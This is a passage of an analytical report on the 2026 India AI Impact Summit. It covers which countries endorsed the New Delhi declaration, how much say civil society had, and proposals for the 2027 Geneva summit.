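Global South countries made up 36 of the 90 endorsing countries, or 40 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in Paris. Counting Armenia and the four Central Asian states would raise the New Delhi figure to 41 countries, and adding Fiji, which the table puts under "all others", would raise it to 42. The gain since Paris is clear however one classifies China or the Gulf.

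Eleven of the 20 foreign leaders scheduled to attend the first summit in the Global South were European, according to the High Commission of India, Colombo's *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The foreign ministry's spokesman confirmed the total of 20 afterwards and said that 100 countries were represented, with 45 ministerial delegations, according to The Tribune's *Event has been a grand success* (2026). Other counts are higher. Singh and colleagues give 22 heads of state or government, and The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* puts attendance at about 118 countries.

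### African governments

In CIPESA's *India AI Impact Summit: A Missed Opportunity for Africa's Voice in Global AI Governance*, Nalwoga describes a "stark representation gap". By her count, Mauritius and Seychelles were the only African countries to send a head of state, while Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo sent ministers. She also writes that only 11 African countries endorsed the declaration, out of the 92 countries that attended.

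Her figures need small corrections. News On AIR's *Global leaders arrive in New Delhi for India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) confirms that the prime minister of Mauritius and the vice-president of Seychelles arrived, but neither was a head of state. Twelve African countries endorsed the declaration: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, the Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. All 12 were already on an earlier official list of 89 entries, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Her 92 looks like a count of endorsers, taken from the entries on the later list.

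Nalwoga's four ministers are harder to check, because the High Commission's press release gives only a total for ministerial delegations. Other Africans also attended. Adhana (2026), in *Global South cooperation takes centre stage at India AI impact summit 2026*, reported contributions from representatives of Ghana and Uganda on the first day, and ITWeb Africa's *Global South wins hearts at India AI Impact Summit* described delegates from both countries calling for stronger AI partnerships. Ghana and Uganda did not endorse the declaration, and neither did Togo, whose minister attended. Nalwoga names no leader or minister from seven of the 12 African countries that did endorse it.

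None of this overturns her main complaint. Two of the 20 foreign leaders came from Africa, and more than three-quarters of the continent's 54 states did not endorse. African states made up 13 per cent of the endorsing countries, barely more than the 12 per cent in Paris, so almost all of the Global South's gain came from Latin America and Asia.

Nalwoga infers from the low number of endorsements that India consulted African governments too little, or that the agenda did not match their priorities. She also mentions that African governments have little money for attending summits. Cost could explain the low attendance, but a government can endorse without travelling, so her other two explanations deserve more weight. Nigeria endorsed at all three earlier summits but is missing from the New Delhi list, as are South Africa, Djibouti and the African Union Commission, which all endorsed in Paris.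 They may simply not have replied, rather than objected to anything, but the absence of Africa's most populous country and its main regional body is awkward for a summit about the Global South.

### Brazil and the rest of Latin America

Brazil had missed the Seoul summit, but its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, came to New Delhi. Data Privacy Brasil's *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit* had predicted a large delegation from several ministries. According to the Brazilian journalist Tatiana Dias (2026), in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, the government wanted digital sovereignty, less dependence on American technology companies, and rules made through multilateral bodies. Under Brazil's presidency in 2025, leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies had called on the United Nations to lead the writing of global rules for AI. In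 his speech, Lula attacked the appropriation of citizens' data by a few conglomerates and said that when so few control the algorithms and the infrastructure, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination".

He did get agreements with India itself. The two governments signed a partnership on public digital infrastructure and AI development and a deal on critical minerals, and set a target of $20 billion in trade over five years. But the declaration mentions neither the UN nor multilateralism. It calls for "multistakeholder engagement", a model in which companies take part alongside governments. A year earlier, governments in Paris had at least supported the UN's planned scientific panel and global dialogue on AI.

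Dias reports, citing CircleID, that Lula hesitated before endorsing. CircleID's *AI the squandered opportunity in India* argues that governments' silence on structural problems legitimised the state of affairs they ought to challenge. Rafael Zanatta, director of Data Privacy Brasil, attended the summit and told Dias that India had spent the previous year on an industrial policy of minerals, chips and data centres that suited the United States. During the summit India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, while Brazil had no part in the talks. 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* similarly contrasts Brazil, which wants rights-based regulation and clearer duties for large technology companies, with India, which treats the same companies as "essential infrastructure".

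Brazil's position on the UN can fairly be called "sidelined". The word fits Brazil's presence less well, since President Lula attended, spoke, signed bilateral deals and endorsed the declaration, but he could not change a text that had been ready for at least nine days. Brazil's own policy also makes "sidelined" too simple a description, because after his speech Lula met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and discussed plans to attract investment in data centres.

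Latin America and the Caribbean otherwise made the largest advance of any region. Thirteen countries endorsed, ten for the first time in the series: Bolivia, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago. Bolivia and Guyana were each due to send a vice-president. Uruguay, which had endorsed in Paris, did not endorse this time, and neither did Argentina. The Inter-American Dialogue's *AI in the Global South*, an account of a discussion with two Brazilian officials, presents the summit more hopefully than Dias does, as a shift towards a stronger voice for emerging economies.

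### Asian governments besides India

In India's own neighbourhood, Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka all endorsed for the first time, and the leaders of Bhutan and Sri Lanka were on the guest list. Pakistan, India's long-standing rival, did not endorse. Further east, Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar and the Philippines endorsed, but Vietnam, Malaysia and Thailand did not, although Thailand had done so in Paris. Indonesia's representatives spoke on the first day about shared learning and infrastructure. Iran also endorsed.

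China, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Oman and the United Arab Emirates make up the separately counted group. The UAE was due to send Abu Dhabi's crown prince. The timing may have kept some Asian and African participants away. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* cites former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson's point that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

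### A text that almost anyone could endorse

Supporters see the range of endorsers as the achievement. The United States, which had refused to endorse in Paris, joined China, Russia and the rest of the G7 in endorsing in New Delhi. Kulkarni credits the change of subject, because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree about benefits. But he overstates the growth in numbers by comparing New Delhi's 91 endorsers with 11 for Seoul. That figure counts only endorsers of the Seoul leaders' text, and 27 countries and the EU endorsed the ministers' statement there the next day.

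The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and sets no deadlines. Singh and colleagues note that it omits the word "safety". It also omits "risk", "human rights", "developing countries" and "Global South", even though the 2023 Bletchley declaration had included language on helping developing countries. Governments recognised the importance of affordable "AI resources" for all countries, but did not mention computing power or data, or promise either to anyone. These omissions probably helped the declaration win wide support. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may back voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance of AI. If so, India might have lost the American endorsement had the text given the UN the lead, as Brazil wanted.

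In GIGA's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Sangeeta Mahapatra says that rising electricity demand and potential job losses went unaddressed. This goes too far on energy, since governments gave it a paragraph of the declaration and endorsed the idea of efficient systems. She is more accurate on jobs, because the declaration offers retraining but never mentions that people might lose work.

The two readings differ most on sovereignty. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) credits the summit with an agenda of "sovereignty and cooperation". The declaration mentions sovereignty once, as something that cooperation should respect. According to Brookings, American officials in New Delhi used the term differently, saying that partner countries could build "sovereign" AI on exported American chips, cloud services and models. A government might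 reasonably accept that offer as the quickest route to working systems, but it would still depend on foreign suppliers, which was Lula's complaint. The investment that Kulkarni lists, more than $200 billion, is meant for India, so it is weak evidence about access in Africa or Latin America.

Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and India's Sarvam AI, made separate voluntary commitments to test their systems better in under-represented languages and cultural settings, and to publish aggregated figures on how people use AI. Kulkarni reports that the figures are due by the next summit, in Geneva. The governments' declaration has no deadline.

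## Civil society access at New Delhi, and proposals for later summits

New Delhi was the first summit in the series that the public could attend without an invitation. The Indian government accredited sessions run by civil society groups, some on the official agenda and others as satellite events. It also set up expert engagement groups alongside the seven working groups, according to Hickok and colleagues. More than 500 organisations were consulted on the summit's themes, according to a trade-press report, AI Spectrum India's *India positions itself as global AI bridge*. France had given the same round number for its civil society meetings before the Paris summit, but the Indian figure does not separate civil society groups from companies.

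Brookings reports 600,000 recorded participants at New Delhi, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley Park. The comparison is misleading because New Delhi was partly a public exhibition, while the earlier summits were mostly for invited guests. Catherine Davison's report for the development news site Devex, *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026), gives an estimate of 50,000 people at the main venue, many of them looking for jobs or funding for non-profit projects. Reaching 600,000 in five days would take 120,000 new visitors a day, so the larger figure probably includes repeat visits, other sites or registrations. Neither figure shows how many participants came from civil society.

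The best-documented civil society effort was MAP-AI (Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance). It was run by the Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with rights groups and academics, and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*, they gave travel support to about 50 academics and civil society experts, mostly from the Global Majority. They also held seven preparatory events, four of them accredited by the Indian government, in cities including Buenos Aires and Cape Town.

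In New Delhi, MAP-AI held a forum on 16 February for close to 300 people from universities and civil society. An official satellite event the next day drew more than 400 people from over 55 countries. Civil society made up 40 per cent of the participants the organisers classified, and governments 13 per cent. South Asia, Africa and Latin America together accounted for 55 per cent, though only 21 people came from Latin America, compared with 71 from North America. Google, Amazon and Airbnb were among the sponsors, which may trouble campaigners who want tighter rules for those companies.

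### The complaints about access

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, spoke to heads of state and senior executives on 19 February. Hickok and her co-authors report that the organisers did not let civil society attend that day. Brookings reports that Alondra Nelson, the former White House science adviser, made the same complaint at the summit. Neither account includes a reply from the organisers. Security for some 20 foreign leaders might explain a short guest list, but it doesn't explain why the organisers admitted company executives but not civil society.

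The AI Now Institute had pointed out a month earlier that hosts kept the second day of each summit for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few civil society participants. Even so, the British had let AI Now's director address leaders and executives at Bletchley Park. New Delhi was more closed than Bletchley Park in this respect, although it was the most open summit in the series overall.

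Apar Gupta (2026), an Indian lawyer and founding director of the digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, criticised the programme itself in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, published the day before the opening. He grouped 793 public events on the agenda by organiser. Government bodies, from the national IT ministry to the IT departments of states such as Goa and Telangana, helped organise about 40 per cent of the sessions. Multinational companies, start-ups and industry associations accounted for another 35 per cent.

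That leaves about 200 events for everyone else, including charities, international organisations and any universities that Gupta did not count with the government. He gave percentages without the underlying list, and did not explain how he classified events with several organisers. If he counted a panel run jointly by a ministry and a charity as the government's, his figures understate how many events civil society helped organise. Brookings cites the Internet Freedom Foundation's mapping of the agenda as further evidence, but this appears to be the same count as Gupta's.

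In what he called a rough keyword analysis, Gupta also found that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "productivity" filled the agenda, while "human rights", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level plenaries. This is weak evidence, since he compared the whole agenda with a small part of it. His stronger evidence is that company heads had a "CEO Roundtable", while labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no session of similar rank. He also connected the sparse attendance of Indian groups, especially those working on human rights, to shrinking freedom for civil society in India, which travel grants for foreign visitors do not address.

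Another complaint was that the summit clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. MAP-AI's figures offer a little evidence that the New Year reduced attendance. The holiday fell on the day of MAP-AI's larger meeting, and only about 15 of the roughly 320 people it sorted by region came from Southeast and East Asia, although its organisers may also have had fewer contacts there.

Cost and crowding kept others away or wasted their time. Gupta mentions hotel rooms at up to $6,000 a night, presumably for the most expensive hotels. Davison describes security queues and traffic so bad that some speakers missed their own panels. Many delegates told her that some of the best conversations took place at private dinners in nearby hotels, where people from technology, development and civil society mixed less. Open entry had crowded the halls and pushed some of the serious discussion back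 into invitation-only events.

It had benefits as well. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation told Davison that in every corridor she met young Indians using AI to build businesses and social projects. Few of them would have been on a guest list like Bletchley Park's.

Some critics of the industry did get to speak, but in a poor slot. Nelson appeared with the journalist Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI*, on what Brookings calls the summit's only women-only panel. The organisers put it in a distant room in the last session of the last day. Some panel had to go last among the 793 events, so the placing alone does not prove that they meant to sideline it.

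### More invitations, little say over the agenda

Civil society groups met ten days before the opening to discuss the summit. Data Privacy Brasil, which produced the slides, had founded the Global South Alliance, a civil society network, in 2022 with Nigeria's Paradigm Initiative and India's Aapti Institute. In the slides, *Civil society open meeting* (2026), it complained that groups had no formal way to take part in the preparations, so access depended on informal diplomacy and personal networks. It also objected that nobody had made clear how negotiators would use civil society's suggestions for the final declaration.

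Campaigners had published open letters before the Bletchley Park and Paris summits. Data Privacy Brasil told participants that this meeting was meant to share information and build solidarity, not to produce a letter. A letter would probably have come too late to affect the declaration, because governments had almost settled its wording by 10 February.

After the summit, a coalition of digital rights groups complained that the organisers had not meaningfully taken up recommendations from grassroots organisations, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*. Those recommendations included transparency duties and independent oversight. Amnesty International criticised the results more broadly, arguing that voluntary pledges cannot replace enforceable rules.

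Hickok and colleagues attribute this "participation paradox", in which civil society gets more invitations but little say, to how hosts structure the summits. Governments negotiate in one track while civil society holds panels in another, and no procedure carries conclusions from the panels to the negotiations, so adding panels does not give civil society more influence. They also object that India granted civil society its place instead of negotiating the terms. They propose "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together before anyone settles the outcome.

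The four authors lead or work for the two organisations behind MAP-AI, so they knew the process well, but they also have an interest in a larger role for groups like theirs. Their project is a partial exception to the paradox. The Global Network Initiative says MAP-AI contributed to two of the expert engagement groups and helped shape the companies' voluntary commitments on AI in more languages. It also believes a year of contact with Indian officials made them more open to outside participation. If both claims are right, civil society influenced the companies' commitments and the summit's format, but its influence on the governments' declaration is harder to find.

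Some groups question whether to attend the summits at all. The AI Now Institute asked, "Should we even engage?", and argued that campaigns against AI companies are most effective at national level, or at local level for data centres, and that summits may distract from them. Voluntary commitments can also create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before.

AI Now argues for taking part in the summits because they attract public attention. The British focus on future catastrophe provoked an argument about present harms, and the French theme of public interest AI gave campaigners an opening to talk about competition. AI Now admitted that this opening was narrow, since people remembered Paris for President Macron's promotion of French companies. It decided to use the attention around New Delhi for a series of conversations with critics and builders of AI, run with the Aapti Institute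 and a group called The Maybe. AI Now can do this without a seat in the negotiations, but it gives up any chance of changing the negotiated text.

### What reformers want to change

Shortly after the summit, the MAP-AI organisers set out their proposals in the Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*. They developed these proposals further on 6 May 2026 at an online workshop with more than 65 participants, co-hosted by the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, which is helping to prepare the next summit. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes that workshop. Velasco and colleagues proposed a rival design, the two-track plan, in the memo they wrote before the Paris summit.

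| Proposal | What it would gain | What it would cost or leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| A secretariat | Continuity between hosts, and one place to send submissions | Needs money and agreement; each host loses some freedom |
| A public register of commitments | Outsiders could check who had kept their promises | Cannot compel anyone; governments might promise less |
| A set route for outside input | Influence before governments settle the agenda and text | Slower preparation, and disputes over who represents whom |
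| Travel and visa support | Groups with small budgets could attend | Improves attendance more than influence |
| Two tracks | Quicker agreement among countries with advanced AI | Leaves most of the Global South outside the core |

Funded travel was the most consistent request at the May workshop, where participants from the Global Majority called it a prerequisite. They are right that people can't influence a meeting if a refused visa keeps them away. But the four dozen experts MAP-AI helped to reach New Delhi were still shut out on 19 February, so funding travel solves only part of the problem.

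Of the proposals, a set process for input would do most to increase civil society's influence. The Global Network Initiative wants working groups, steering committees or expert groups through which outsiders can contribute to the agenda and the drafting. It also wants hosts to publish a timetable, the written submissions, and summaries of how those submissions affected decisions. This resembles the duty to respond that French campaigners proposed before the Paris summit, but hosts could still reject every suggestion.

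Workshop participants asked for a register of commitments that lists who is responsible for each one and the deadline, with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. One model was the "traffic-light" tracking used for the UN's reviews of countries' human rights records. The North American group preferred annual reviews with formal procedures but accepted that a simple tracker was more achievable.

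A secretariat could keep such a register, although its value to civil society depends on whom it answers to. Velasco and colleagues recommend a small core team that stays from one summit to the next, while each host still shapes its own event. They worry that a full secretariat would reduce the interest of leaders who like to shape summits themselves. Housing a secretariat in an existing organisation raises another difficulty. The OECD, for example, has the staff, but China is not a member.

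### Who would be outside the core

Under the two-track plan, Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, and Track 2 would cover how AI can serve the public. Countries would qualify for Track 1 on criteria such as their AI capabilities, the developers based there, their concentration of experts and their regulation. The leading AI companies would also join, possibly as observers. The memo's recommendations include no equivalent place for civil society.

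Velasco and her co-authors list 15 countries, along with the European Union, that might qualify for the core. India is the only one from the Global South. China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are also on the list, but no African or Latin American country is. Of the eight Global South governments that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, seven would be outside the core: Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Kenya would be outside even though it belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes, whose technical work Velasco and her co-authors want the summits to build on.

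Only Track 1 countries would be eligible to host, and they would also choose the hosts and set the agenda on advanced AI. Hosting would rotate between regions "when feasible", but the memo's list of Track 1 countries includes none from Africa or Latin America. Switzerland isn't on the list either, so Geneva would not have been eligible. The host would set the Track 2 agenda, and a committee of Track 1 members could propose whom to invite. The memo also advises governments to concentrate their political declarations on Track 1 and use Track 2 for other outputs.

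Small groups agree more easily, and according to the memo, countries with fewer resources already have a voice on wider AI questions in global institutions. The New Delhi declaration gives some support to this case for a small group, because 90 countries endorsed it and it does not mention safety or risk. The memo also says that the series should bring in Global South perspectives and that the criteria need regular review.

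The plan's weakness is that it would give countries without leading AI companies a say mainly about the benefits of advanced AI, even though they too live with its consequences. The memo has 30 authors, all at institutions in Europe, North America and China, including two at Google DeepMind. None is based in a country the plan would leave out. A less exclusive version could reserve seats in the core for each region and for civil society. Agreement would be slower, but a group of 20 or 25 would still be far smaller than the one in New Delhi.

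### The UN Dialogue and the preparations for Geneva

The United Nations tried the opposite approach in July 2026, when it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The General Assembly had established the dialogue for governments and others. It drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

The Global South Alliance took its demands to the UN Dialogue in a *Joint statement* with the Global Digital Justice Forum. The two networks argued that the many summits on AI governance had failed to tackle the core issues. They asked the Dialogue to end "AI extractivism", meaning the taking of labour, minerals, energy and water from the South to build AI that others control. They also asked for the countries most responsible to carry more of the burden, as in climate agreements, and for rules to hold companies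 to account, fairer governance of data, and investment in publicly owned computing power. All five demands are about which issues AI governance should address, whereas much of the argument about the summits had been about who could take part.

Wide membership did not settle the question of seats for civil society, however. Five coalitions, including the Global South Alliance and MAP-AI, reviewed the meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published on 31 July. They praised the co-chairs and welcomed the start, but found that women and Indigenous Peoples were insufficiently represented and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly. Their requests for the second Dialogue were practical:

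- help with visas, especially for people from the Global South;
- consultations online and in each region beforehand;
- at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels;
- a way to contribute for people who cannot attend or do not get to speak.

The coalitions also asked the UN to build stronger links with the AI summits. That could help with continuity, but the UN meeting has the same main defect as the summits, since it also gave civil society more opportunity to speak than to negotiate.

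Switzerland has set its summit for 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, a Geneva conference centre, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that the minister, Albert Rösti, made this call at the UN Dialogue on behalf of the Freedom Online Coalition of some 40 governments. He was referring to the UN's practices, but campaigners can now hold the Swiss summit to the same standard. He also said that Switzerland would stress the participation of everyone in AI, including developing countries.

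Swiss officials had told the May workshop that hearing people and companies from the Global South was a particular priority. They also wanted to give the series more continuity without duplicating the UN Dialogue. They mentioned that the United Arab Emirates and Japan were interested in hosting later summits.

The main opening for outsiders so far is a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says these will include consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, and that organisers can announce events through the summit's website. The events vary considerably. ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported that one in September brought together the Lake Geneva region's digital security and trust sector in Lausanne. A regional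 gathering like this gives a rights group in Kampala little access to the summit.

ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* describes an earlier consultation that combined an invitation-only roundtable with an open online call. The roundtable took place in Zurich on 1 April, with two Swiss ambassadors among the moderators, and the call drew 55 written submissions. The call at least let people contribute without travelling, and it came more than a year before the summit, when officials could still use the answers.

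The Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the summit. It has ruled that sponsors may not influence the strategy, official agenda or political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The rule addresses one worry about corporate influence, but companies can still shape a summit as guests and speakers. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is leading the preparations.

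The government's August announcements list civil society among the participants, but do not mention public registration, a travel fund or a role for outsiders in drafting the declaration. Brookings had asked that civil society help design the agenda and get support with visas and costs, since Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities. The second UN Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, a month before the summit, so a group from Nairobi or São Paulo attending both will have to pay for two long trips.
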